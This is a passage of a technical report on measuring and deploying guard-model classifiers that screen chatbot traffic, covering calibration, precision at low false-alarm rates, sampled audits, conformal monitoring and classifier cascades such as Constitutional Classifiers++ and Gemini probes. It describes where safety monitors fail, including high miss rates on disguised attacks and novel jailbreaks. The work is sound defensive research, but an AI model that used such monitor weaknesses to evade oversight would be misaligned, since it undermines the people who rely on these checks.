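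Isotonic regression does not assume a particular shape for the correction. It sorts the labelled items by score and fits the step function that best matches the observed harm and never decreases as the score rises. Suppose four equally large groups, from the lowest scores to the highest, contain 2%, 10%, 6% and 40% harmful items. The second group's rate is higher than the third's, so the method merges the two and assigns 8% to both. It never reverses the original ranking, but it creates ties, so a reviewer can no longer tell which of two tied exchanges to read first. The operator can avoid this by ranking with the raw score and using the corrected score only for the cut-offs.

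Fitting the staircase also takes more labels than fitting the two numbers of Platt scaling, especially at the top of the score range. If the three highest-scoring exchanges in the labelled sample all happen to be harmful, the method will assign a probability of 1 to every later exchange with a score that high. There is little direct evidence on which correction suits guard models best. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), a study of robots that steer by camera, isotonic regression worked best on one of three tasks, and a more flexible variant that allows small reversals of order worked best on the other two.

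### Correcting a score without labels

An operator with no labelled data can try contextual calibration. The operator gives the guard model an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats any difference between the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as bias. The original Llama Guard gives a space a 75.5% probability of being safe. To correct for this, the operator divides each later probability of "safe" by 0.755 and each probability of "unsafe" by 0.245, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 3, so a risk score of 0.30 becomes 0.57. Like Platt scaling, the method keeps the ranking of inputs but can change verdicts.

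In tests by Liu and colleagues, correcting scores with a blank input lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of six guard models, though never by more than three points. On responses, it raised the average ECE for seven of nine models. A blank input is a questionable test of bias because a blank message is safe, and a good classifier should rate it as safe. WildGuard gives it a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of harm by 199 and turns a score of 0.01 into 0.67. On two datasets that contain only harmful prompts, this reduced WildGuard's ECE almost to zero. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most prompts are safe, the ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. The increase would be larger in ordinary traffic, which is almost entirely benign.

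Liu and colleagues also tried batch calibration, which divides each probability by its average over a batch of unlabelled items. This works as if the two labels were equally common. On the harmful prompts of HarmBench, it raised WildGuard's ECE from 6.3% to 30.6%. In the running example it would make the opposite mistake. If a guard model correctly gave a low average risk, batch calibration would scale up its scores until harm looked common.

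### Calibration during training

Developers can also train a guard model to be better calibrated from the start. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text, and the ECE of two Llama Guard models on BeaverTails fell by 35% to 40%. The larger of the two still had an ECE of 0.23.

*UniGuard* (2026) added a penalty for miscalibration to the training of a small guard model, then tested whether a confidence threshold would carry over to new kinds of input. The model classified an item itself if its confidence was above the threshold and otherwise deferred to a person or a stronger model. With a threshold tuned on development data, it classified 73% to 78% of items on three unfamiliar benchmarks. A version trained without the penalty was accurate on the items it classified but deferred far more often. High accuracy on classified items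 can therefore simply mean that the model defers the hard ones, so an operator should ask for both the accuracy and the share of items classified.

Remapping scores cannot recover an order among tied items, such as those to which Classifier 2 gave identical scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. When the false positive rate was held at 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall.

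## Measuring precision among the highest-risk items

A team that can read 1,000 exchanges a day needs to know how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring ones are harmful. High-risk precision is the fraction of these top items that are harmful. The operator can define the top by a number of items (precision in the top k) or by a score (precision above a threshold). Checking calibration in the top bins also helps, but most published calibration figures average over all of a classifier's scores, and 1,000 exchanges are only 0.1% of a day's traffic in the running example.

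### Five measures

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Precision in the top k | Of the k exchanges that reviewers will read, what share is harmful? |
| Precision above a threshold | Of the exchanges that trigger this action, what share is harmful? |
| Recall at a fixed FPR | If the operator accepts false alarms on this share of benign exchanges, what share of the harmful ones does the classifier catch? |
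| Area under the ROC curve | How often does a random harmful exchange score higher than a random benign one? |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | How high does precision stay as the operator lowers the threshold to catch more harm? |

In the running example, threshold B flags about 1,000 exchanges, so precision in the top 1,000 is the same as precision at B, 50%. When k is larger than the number of harmful exchanges, even a perfect ranking can't reach 100% precision in the top k. With 1,000 harmful exchanges in the day's traffic, the highest possible precision in the top 10,000 is 10%.

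The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every threshold. The area under it is approximately the average of the precision values at each harmful exchange in the ranking. A random ranking has a ROC area of 0.5 on any traffic, but its precision-recall area equals the base rate, which is 0.001 in the running example and 0.5 on a half-harmful test set. A precision-recall area from a benchmark therefore doesn't apply to a deployment with a different base rate. It also doesn't measure calibration. Lek and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard had a high precision-recall area but also made many errors with over 90% confidence.

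### A good average with a poor top

Classifiers 3 and 4 are invented for the running example. Classifier 3 scores 1% of the benign exchanges (9,990) above every harmful exchange and the rest below them all. Classifier 4 scores half of the harmful exchanges above everything else and scatters the other half at random among the benign ones.

| | Classifier 3 | Classifier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.99 | 0.75 |
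| Best accuracy on a half-harmful test set | 99.5% | 75% |
| Best F1 on the same set | 0.995 | 0.67 |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 100% | 50.5% |
| Recall at 0.1% FPR | 0% | 50% |
| Harmful exchanges in the top 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Precision-recall area on the day's traffic | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Classifier 3 is nearly perfect by accuracy, F1 and ROC area, yet a team that reads its 1,000 highest-scored exchanges would find no harmful ones. By these three measures, the 9,990 badly placed benign exchanges are a 1% error, which is correct but unhelpful when they outnumber the harmful exchanges by ten to one. Classifier 3 would still be the better choice for an operator who could check 11,000 exchanges a day, because it would find all 1,000 harmful ones and Classifier 4 would find only about 505. So the operator should measure precision among as many of the highest-scored exchanges as it can check.

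Recall at 1% FPR doesn't reveal Classifier 3's fault either, because 1% is too loose for traffic in which only 0.1% is harmful. *WaveDetect* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, reports recall at 0.1% FPR for this reason. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a similar earlier result for AI agents, in which a monitor that ranked well did not necessarily give useful first alerts at low false-alarm rates. Strict rates need large test sets, though, because at an FPR of 0.05%, even 100,000 benign items produce only about 50 false alarms.

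Small details of the calculation can also change the result. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) recomputed the error rates of 21 published classifiers. The original code had estimated each rate by interpolating between points on the ROC curve instead of counting the items that crossed the threshold. For one classifier, interpolation gave an FPR of 50%, while counting gave 23 false alarms in 1,500 benign items, or 1.5%.

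Tied scores are another problem. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that a yes-or-no verdict reduces the underlying probability to one bit and loses most of its ranking information. If 5,000 exchanges share the top score, precision in the top 1,000 depends on which of them the software happens to list first.

As with calibration, the operator should measure a threshold on held-out data. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of security alerts, fixed thresholds on three simulated environments and applied them unchanged to seven others. It also merged all alerts about the same entity within 24 hours into one dossier, then simulated a team that reviewed the k highest-scored dossiers each day. A chatbot operator could likewise count a hundred flagged exchanges from one user as one case, if its reviewers handle them together.

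### Reasoning's Razor

Many recent guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and their developers usually report higher accuracy or F1 as a result. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., October 2025), a paper from Apple, tested whether reasoning also helps at low false positive rates. It compared the same models with and without reasoning on two tasks. The first was to judge whether a prompt or response is safe, using nine benchmark sets, and the second was to judge whether an answer is faithful to a reference document or contains invented claims (hallucinations), using six.

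They tested five general-purpose models from the Llama and Qwen families and three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1), all without further training. They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the training data of GuardReasoner, a reasoning guard, and tested two versions of Lynx, a hallucination detector. They calculated scores by normalising the logits of the two possible labels. In one mode they read the logits after the explanation, and in the other they read them straight away.

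The table gives averages over the safety benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning | Recall at 1% FPR, no reasoning | Recall at 1% FPR, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 76.9 | 80.6 | 40.0 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0 | 77.7 | 31.8 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5 | 81.8 | 36.1 | 24.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4 | 80.6 | 31.7 | 8.1 |
| K2-Think | 81.7 | 82.4 | 39.8 | 16.1 |
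| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 81.9 | 80.2 | 39.9 | 22.3 |

Reasoning raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 3.7 points but cut its recall at 1% FPR by almost two thirds. In the running example, the model would catch 138 harmful exchanges a day instead of 400, with the same 9,990 false alarms. Reasoning also lowered average recall at 1% FPR for all eight models without fine-tuning, while raising accuracy for six of them, usually by a point or two.

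The hallucination results show how ROC area can mislead. With reasoning, Lynx-8B's accuracy rose from 71.9% to 83.0% and its ROC area from 0.843 to 0.876, but its recall at 1% FPR fell from 46.5% to 35.4%. At 5% FPR, recall was slightly higher with reasoning (60.5%) than without it (59.0%), so reasoning may be the better choice for an operator who can tolerate more false alarms.

### Why the top gets worse

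Reasoning pushes scores towards 0 and 1, including the scores of items the model gets wrong. Without reasoning, the fine-tuned Llama gave many of its mistakes scores between 0.3 and 0.7, so a stricter threshold could exclude them. With reasoning, most of its scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, where its mistakes were mixed in with correct verdicts.

To track this, Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token and read the score at that point. In one example, the estimated probability that a safe prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. On average, the scores of false positives rose steadily as the reasoning went on. Part of that rise is a selection effect, because a false positive is by definition an item whose final score is above 0.5. This selection doesn't affect the difference between the two score distributions.

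Reasoning can still raise accuracy because it corrects many uncertain mistakes. Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items when it answered directly. Reasoning corrected 705 of these and introduced 63 new false alarms, a large improvement at a threshold of 0.5. But a limit of 1% FPR allows only ten false alarms per 1,000 benign items. If 30 of those 1,000 items have near-certain scores, the threshold has to rise above the scores of 20 of them, which may exclude most of the harmful items. On the HarmBench responses, the fine-tuned model with reasoning had 89% recall at the ordinary threshold and 0% at 1% FPR.

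Temperature scaling can't fix this, because recall at a fixed FPR depends only on the order of the scores. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain helped somewhat. On ToxicChat, this raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%, although the models still did better overall without reasoning.

Asking the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 worked worse than computing a token score from its logits. When QwQ-32B answered directly, its average recall at 1% FPR was 30.6% with token scores and 10.0% with stated confidence, which had zero recall on five of the nine benchmark sets. With reasoning, average recall was 16.8% and 15.5%, respectively. The two methods ranked items similarly overall, with an average rank correlation above 0.8, so the gap is probably due to too many items sharing the highest stated scores. If 3% of benign items share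 the top value, any threshold that flags anything has an FPR of at least 3%, so recall at 1% FPR is zero. This fits Hu's finding that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities but worse at ranking errors.

Chegini and colleagues recommend averaging the scores a model gives with and without reasoning. For QwQ-32B on the medical questions in CovidQA, recall at 1% FPR was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% for the average. CovidQA is one of the sets where reasoning helped, because it produced few false positives there to begin with. The case for averaging is weaker on safety, where it beat direct answers by at most 1.3 points for three of the five general-purpose models and trailed them by up to 3.1 points for the other two. Averaging also takes slightly more compute than reasoning alone, so an operator who needs a low FPR might as well use the direct score.

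Some of the benchmarks may exaggerate the effect. If a benchmark wrongly labels a few harmful items as benign, a good classifier will score them near 1, and they will count as false alarms, using up the few that a 1% FPR allows. Reviewers should read the highest-scoring "benign" items in a test set before trusting its result at 1% FPR.

### Follow-up studies from 2026

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, found a similar gap. A small model that outputs only labels had 44.8% recall at 1% FPR, while a reasoning guard about three times its size had 10.1%. This supports the Apple result, but the two models also differ in architecture, so the comparison doesn't show whether reasoning caused the gap. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, which reported the guard with 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, has the same limitation. All three studies also rely on GuardReasoner's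 training data or on guards from the same family, so the evidence on fine-tuned reasoning guards comes largely from one training recipe.

Na did run a controlled comparison for F1. On the same Llama-3.2-1B base, F1 was 81.35 after training with reasoning and 81.42 after training on labels alone. This casts doubt on the other half of the trade-off, that reasoning improves accuracy. In *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for moderation under changing rules, turning on DeepSeek-v3.1's thinking mode lowered its F1 from 0.57 to 0.47 and made it seven times slower.

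Na explains the mechanism differently from Chegini and colleagues. A probe on the reasoning guard's activations gave about the same confidence, 0.67, early in the reasoning and at the verdict, and resampling the reasoning changed the majority verdict on only 5% of inputs. Na concludes that the guard mostly justifies a verdict it has already reached. The two findings may be compatible, since one concerns internal activations and the other the label probabilities of false positives, but nobody has reconciled them on the same model.

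Outside safety, the evidence is mixed. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested the same models on general benchmarks with thinking on and off. Confidence signals were better with thinking off in all four pooled comparisons, but on only three of five individual datasets. Models built for reasoning, however, had very slightly better confidence signals than other models.

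Skipping the reasoning can also make verdicts less reliable. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied models that judge which of two responses is better. On 12% to 49% of the pairs, three Qwen3 judges would not have begun with a verdict. When forced to give one on those pairs, they mostly chose whichever response came first. A guard model judges one item at a time, so it may not have this bias, but the finding is another reason to log the combined probability of the two verdicts.

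### Estimating precision and recall from a sample

In practice the operator doesn't know which exchanges are harmful and has to estimate precision by having people review a random sample of the flagged ones. If a share p of n reviewed exchanges is harmful, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At threshold B, where p is about 0.5, reviewing 50 exchanges gives a margin of 14 percentage points, so if the observed precision is 50%, the true precision could be anywhere from 36% to 64%. Reviewing 1,000 exchanges reduces the margin to 3 points, but B flags about 1,000 a day, so the operator would have to read a full day's flagged exchanges. The operator would then know that day's precision exactly, and the 3-point margin would apply when using it to estimate precision on similar days.

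Recall is much harder to estimate, because the harmful exchanges that the classifier missed are among the 999,000 it didn't flag. Suppose reviewers read a random 10,000 of these, which takes 167 hours at one minute each, and find five harmful ones. Each represents about 100 exchanges, so the best estimate is 500 missed a day. But because five is a small count, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% Poisson interval is 1.6 to 11.7, which implies between 160 and 1,170 missed exchanges. The classifier caught 500 harmful exchanges, so recall is between 30% and 75%.

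Finding no harmful items in an audit doesn't prove perfect recall either. If a sample of n exchanges contains none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For a sample of 10,000, that is 0.03%, or up to 300 missed a day.

The operator can do better with the same 10,000 reviews by using the score to choose which exchanges to review. Harm is far more common between thresholds A and B than below A, so reviewers could read 1,000 exchanges from this middle band and 9,000 from below A.

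| Band | Exchanges | Reviewed | Each review stands for | Harmful found | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between A and B | 9,790 | 1,000 | 9.8 | 31 | 303 |
| Below A | 989,210 | 9,000 | 110 | 2 | 220 |

Without the weights in the fourth column, the operator would treat 33 harmful exchanges in 10,000 reviews as typical of all unflagged traffic, estimate 3,300 misses and conclude that recall was 13%. The weighted estimate is 523 misses, with an interval of roughly 310 to 1,110, so recall is between about 31% and 62%.

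The new interval excludes the higher values of recall but barely changes the lower end. The lower end depends on the two exchanges found below A, each of which represents 110 exchanges. Over many audits, the typical error falls by about 30%, a reduction that would otherwise require twice as many reviews. To raise the lower end, the operator has to review more exchanges from the bottom band, for example by pooling audits over several weeks.

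Reviewers' mistakes can matter more than the sampling. If reviewers wrongly mark one benign exchange in 1,000 as harmful, the plain audit of 10,000 will count ten benign exchanges as harmful along with the five that are, and estimated recall will fall from 50% to 25%. A second person should therefore check every unflagged exchange that the first reviewer calls harmful, which takes little time because there are so few.

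### Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate

A threshold that had a 1% FPR on a test set may have a higher FPR on new traffic by chance. Conformal risk control chooses a slightly stricter threshold so that the average error rate on new data stays within a chosen limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) used it to decide when to stop a chatbot partway through an answer or conversation. A separate model scores the output after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score crosses the threshold.

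Schirmer and colleagues use a score that is high for safe text. Restated for a risk score, the operator takes n benign conversations and records the highest score that each one reached at any step, because one crossing is enough for an alarm. The operator then picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where k is the number of these conversations that would set off an alarm and ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With 1,000 benign conversations and a limit of 1%, k can be at most nine.

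The guarantee comes from ranking conversations by score. If a new benign conversation comes from the same source as the 1,000 old ones, it is equally likely to have any of the 1,001 ranks. It can set off an alarm only if it is among the ten highest, which has a probability of 10/1,001, just under 1%. The score doesn't have to be calibrated for the guarantee to hold, but stricter limits require more data. A limit of 1% needs at least 99 benign conversations, and threshold B's limit of 0.05% needs at least 1,999.

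The false-alarm rate per conversation also matters. If each turn had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of benign 20-turn conversations would be interrupted.

The limit holds on average over possible calibration sets, so it may not hold for a particular operator's set. With n = 1,000 and k = 9, the chosen threshold has about a 46% chance of having a true FPR above 1%. Schirmer and colleagues therefore also test a stricter version that keeps the rate within the limit with a stated probability. For 95% confidence in this example, an exact binomial calculation allows four false alarms in the calibration set instead of nine.

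They compared both versions with e-valuator, a more complex method that uses the whole history of scores. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a news summary of the paper, gives results for the average-rate version, which it calls CRC Monitor, at a false-alarm limit of 20%.

| Task | Caught, CRC Monitor | Caught, e-valuator | Average point of alarm, CRC Monitor | Average point of alarm, e-valuator |
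|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong maths solutions by Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Wrong maths solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm, single harmful answers | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Anthropic Red Teaming, harmful conversations | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The last two columns show how far through the output each alarm was raised. CRC Monitor usually performed as well as e-valuator and often raised the alarm earlier, except on the red-teaming conversations, where it caught far fewer. The choice of score made a larger difference than the choice of method. For FineHarm, the scoring model had been trained to detect harm token by token, while the red-teaming test used Llama Guard, which wasn't trained for that task.

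A false-alarm limit of 20% is much too high for ordinary chatbot traffic. If each of the running example's million exchanges were a separate conversation, the monitor could interrupt almost 200,000 benign ones a day. With 32% recall, about 0.16% of its alarms would be genuine, only slightly above the base rate of 0.1%. A monitor can therefore meet its guaranteed limit even when almost all its alarms are false. Schirmer and colleagues list their limits for only one experiment, where they range from 5% to 50%, so the results provide little evidence about performance at 1% or below.

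The same method can limit the share of harmful conversations that the monitor misses. This requires labelled harmful examples, and the false-alarm rate then depends on how well the score separates harmful conversations from harmless ones. The operator needs to check which rate the guarantee covers. *CORA* (2026), which applies the method to agents that operate mobile apps, limits harmful actions as a share of all actions and suggests a limit of 1%. With traffic like the running example's, of which only 0.1% is harmful, a monitor that never intervened would meet that limit.

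Precision is harder to guarantee because it can go up or down as the threshold rises. Conformal risk control needs an error rate that only moves one way as the threshold changes, as stated in the theorem in *CARE* (2026), a paper on medical summaries. Learn-Then-Test, an alternative described in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), drops this requirement by testing candidate thresholds one at a time with a statistical bound.

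All these guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that calibration items and future items are like random draws from the same pool. A false-alarm guarantee therefore fails if benign traffic changes, and a missed-detection guarantee fails if attackers find a jailbreak unlike those in the calibration set. If the score comes from a probe on the underlying model, a change to that model can also break either guarantee. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) measures the FPR on the same benign items before and after an update, and counts the threshold as damaged if the rate at least doubles or falls to half or less.

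## Routing by score to stronger classifiers and human reviewers

An operator with a million exchanges a day can't have people read them all, and running its best classifier on all of them may be too expensive. It can use scores from a classifier that is cheaper to run to choose which exchanges to send to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer. A system that sends them to a stronger classifier is called a cascade.

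### How a cascade works

The first stage scores every exchange. Exchanges that score below a threshold go through without further checks. The rest go to a slower, more accurate classifier, whose score determines whether the user gets an answer or a refusal.

Suppose the first stage in the running example sends 95% of harmful exchanges and 10% of benign ones to the second stage, which flags 80% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 0.5% of the benign ones.

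| | Harmful | Benign | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Passed on by the first stage | 950 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| Refused by the second stage | 760 | about 500 | 60% |

If the first stage refused everything it flagged, it would refuse one benign user in ten, and fewer than one refusal in a hundred would be justified. Instead, it sends what it flags to the second classifier, so a false positive adds only one extra call, which the user may never notice. The whole system refuses one benign exchange in 2,000.

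In a two-stage cascade, the overall recall and false positive rate are the products of the two stages' rates. If the first stage forwards 95% of harmful exchanges and 10% of benign ones, and the second flags 80% of the harmful exchanges and 0.5% of the benign ones it receives, the cascade's recall is 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% and its false positive rate is 0.10 × 0.005 = 0.05%. The second stage's rates must be measured on forwarded exchanges, because these look more suspicious than average. A second stage that wrongly flags 0.05% of all benign traffic may wrongly flag 0.5% of the benign exchanges it receives in a cascade.

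When the second stage makes the final decision, the cascade refuses only exchanges that the second stage would refuse, so the first stage can't add false refusals, however many benign exchanges it passes on. But the second stage can't catch harmful exchanges that the first stage misses, such as the 50 in the example. The operator should therefore set the first threshold low, and raise it only if the second stage can't handle the volume.

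The cost per exchange is

c₁ + q × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each stage once and q is the share of traffic passed on. If the first stage costs a third as much as the second and q is 10%, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what the second stage would cost on all traffic. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so a cheaper first stage would save more than a stricter threshold.

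### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic built such a system to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic started with a single classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, that read every prompt together with the answer as the chatbot wrote it. This classifier cost 50% more to run than the separate prompt and answer classifiers it replaced.

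Their first cascade had a second stage fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and a first stage about a third of its size. They set the second stage's threshold so that on its own it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Requests for help with weapons are presumably so rare there that this is close to the false positive rate. For the first stage, they chose a threshold that caught the vast majority of the attacks from their own testing. About 10% of traffic then went to the second stage, and the first stage accounted for about 77% of the cost, as in the calculation above. The total cost fell by a factor of 5.4, but the newer second-stage classifier alone would have cut it by a factor of 3, so the cascade contributed a factor of about 1.8.

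The production version replaced the first stage with a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it protects. The probe updates its score as the model writes and smooths it over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't trigger an escalation. In testing, an earlier probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. This would be a serious fault if a flag led straight to a refusal, but it matters much less when a flag only triggers further review.

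The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic. It takes almost no compute to run, so by the formula the cascade uses about 5.5% of the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic, compared with 43% for the first cascade. That matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report over the first cascade. The saving over the single classifier is about fortyfold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute at about 1% if the system were applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic.

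The second stage no longer decides alone. For each escalated exchange, the system combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

If the probe's logit is 4 and the classifier's is −2, the combined logit is 1.3, so the classifier can lower the score without making it negative. Averaging helps because the probe and the external classifier ranked attacks less similarly than two external classifiers did, and differing errors partly cancel out. However, this cascade can refuse something its second stage alone would have allowed.

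| System | Cost relative to the previous generation | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | 150% | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without acting on it. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. However, their version of that older design refused only 0.073%, and the cascade without a probe refused less than the one with it, so the probe's clear benefit is that it reduces compute.

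The evidence that the probe also made the system more robust is weaker. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the first cascade. At the first cascade's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be due to chance.

### What a flag rate leaves open

The paper doesn't report the system's precision. The 0.05% flag rate includes both correct and mistaken refusals, so it doesn't show how many of the refused users were seeking a weapon. Anthropic describes the figure as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Both descriptions can be right only if nearly everything the system refused was harmless.

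The flag rate limits both the false positive rate and precision. In a million exchanges it amounts to 500 refusals, so the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05% even if all 500 are mistakes. Precision can't exceed the base rate divided by the flag rate. If ten exchanges in a million are real attempts to get help with a weapon, precision is at most 10/500, or 2%. If 1,000 are, as in the running example, precision could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Finding the actual precision requires a labelled sample of the refused queries.

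### Two thresholds in front of Gemini

The first stage of a cascade can also refuse some requests itself. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a Google DeepMind system that screens for requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe scores each prompt using the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system treats prompts that score below a lower threshold as benign and those that score above an upper threshold as attacks. It sends only the prompts in between to a language model. This middle range works like the cost rule's review band, with a language model in place of the reviewer.

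The comparison used a weighted average of error rates on nine test sets. A false positive on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false positive on a legitimate security question. The probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, had one of 2.04%. A cascade that sent 8% of prompts to the language model had a lower error than either.

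Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade with Flash had lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. If cost is proportional to the number of calls, one fiftieth corresponds to consulting Flash on about 2% of prompts. Consulting it on 8% would cost about one twelfth as much as using Flash alone, so the 8% and one-fiftieth figures probably describe different threshold settings. The evidence for the saving is much better than the evidence for the lower error, because the error bars for most settings overlap and they found the best settings using the test data.

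The weighted average also hides large differences in error rates between types of prompt. The probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. It missed 8.6% of plain attack prompts and 42% of attack prompts that another model had disguised.

An upper threshold has little benefit for an operator when harm is rare. In the running example, about 1,000 of the million exchanges score above threshold B. Sending those to the stronger model too would add only 0.1% of traffic to its load, and the model might clear some of the 500 that are benign. Anthropic's design sends even the exchanges with the highest probe scores to a second stage. An upper threshold makes more sense when attacks are a large share of traffic or when the second stage is too slow to wait for.

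### Predicting when the stronger model will help

A rule that escalates uncertain cases assumes that the stronger model does better on them, but it may fail on the same ones. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, try to predict the benefit directly. For each labelled item they calculate

value = P(correct label, stronger model) − P(correct label, probe)

The value of calling the stronger model is positive if that model's score would be an improvement. This value depends on the true label, which is unknown at the time of use, so a second probe is trained to predict the value from the activations. The system calls the stronger model only when the predicted value is above a threshold.

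The task was to recognise high-stakes conversations, meaning those that could lead to unsafe interactions. For a wrist scan report labelled low-stakes, the first probe correctly gave a score of 0.051, but the stronger model gave almost 1. A system that escalated the least certain items would have sent the report on and replaced the right answer with the wrong one. The second probe predicted that escalating it would have a value of −0.66, so it was kept back. When a user asked how to damage someone's car, the first probe classified the conversation as low-stakes with high confidence, so uncertainty gave no reason to escalate it, but the second probe's prediction did.

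With a strong second model (Gemma-3-27B) and permission to call it on up to 35% of items, this method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than escalating the least certain items. With a weak second model, which was worse on average than the probe, the advantage was 6.6 points. When allowed to escalate up to 80% of items to the weak model, the system stopped at about 35% because further calls didn't help, whereas a fixed quota would have used all 80%. The operator can also set a limit on calls and use the Learn-Then-Test method from the previous section to keep the system within that limit with a stated probability.

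Half the examples in these test sets were high-stakes, and calls at the rates tested would be expensive on real traffic. A 35% call rate would mean 350,000 calls a day in the running example, and it is more than six times the share that Anthropic's probe passes on. The predictions were also rough. With the strong model, their rank correlation with the true values was 0.33. A corrected false alarm counts as much as a corrected miss in the formula, so an operator who considers a miss 20 times as bad would have to weight the training data accordingly.

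Uncertainty can be a good enough basis for choosing which items to pass on when the second model is clearly better than the first. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* tested 18 guard models on ten benchmarks, correcting their scores before using them for routing. A guard with 2 billion parameters that deferred its uncertain cases to one with 8 billion came within one percentage point of the larger model's accuracy, at 55% lower cost. If cost is proportional to size, running the smaller guard on every item accounts for 25% of the larger model's cost, and the remaining 20% implies that it deferred about a fifth of the items.

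### Which 1,000 exchanges should people read?

Human reviewers differ from a second classifier because their daily capacity is fixed. Kivlichan, Liu and Lin (2021) argued in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* that accuracy and ROC area measure only the model, and proposed measures of how the model and its moderators perform together when review capacity is limited. The same idea works with the costs used throughout this report.

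Suppose the team in the running example can read 1,000 exchanges a day and the classifier's probabilities are calibrated. The team must prioritize among four groups of exchanges. The first two together contain the roughly 1,000 exchanges above threshold B, and the third comes from the band between A and B. The fourth scores even lower but concerns possible weapons, so the loss from a miss is 2,000 instead of 20.

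| Group | Exchanges | p | Harmful | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 400 | 0.95 | 380 | 20 |
| Doubtful | 600 | 0.20 | 120 | 20 |
| Borderline | 2,000 | 0.06 | 120 | 20 |
| Weapons | 500 | 0.01 | 5 | 2,000 |

If the team reads the riskiest exchanges, it gets the clear and doubtful groups. If it reads the least certain ones, with p closest to 0.5, it gets the doubtful group and then 400 borderline exchanges, because the borderline group's 0.06 is slightly closer to 0.5 than the clear group's 0.95. If it ranks exchanges by probability times severity, it gets the weapons group first (0.01 × 2,000 = 20), then the clear group (19), then 100 of the doubtful exchanges (4).

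The loss each choice prevents depends on what happens to the unread exchanges. The operator might answer them all, or let the classifier decide which to block using the cost rule. The table shows the loss a perfect reviewer would prevent in each case, before counting the cost of reading. The last row adds a fourth choice, reading the exchanges where the classifier's own decision has the highest expected cost.

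| The team reads | Harmful found | Loss prevented if unread exchanges go through | Loss prevented if the classifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The riskiest | 500 | 10,000 | 500 |
| The least certain | 144 | 2,880 | 856 |
| Highest probability × severity | 405 | 18,000 | 595 |
| Costliest automatic decisions | 35 | 10,600 | 965 |

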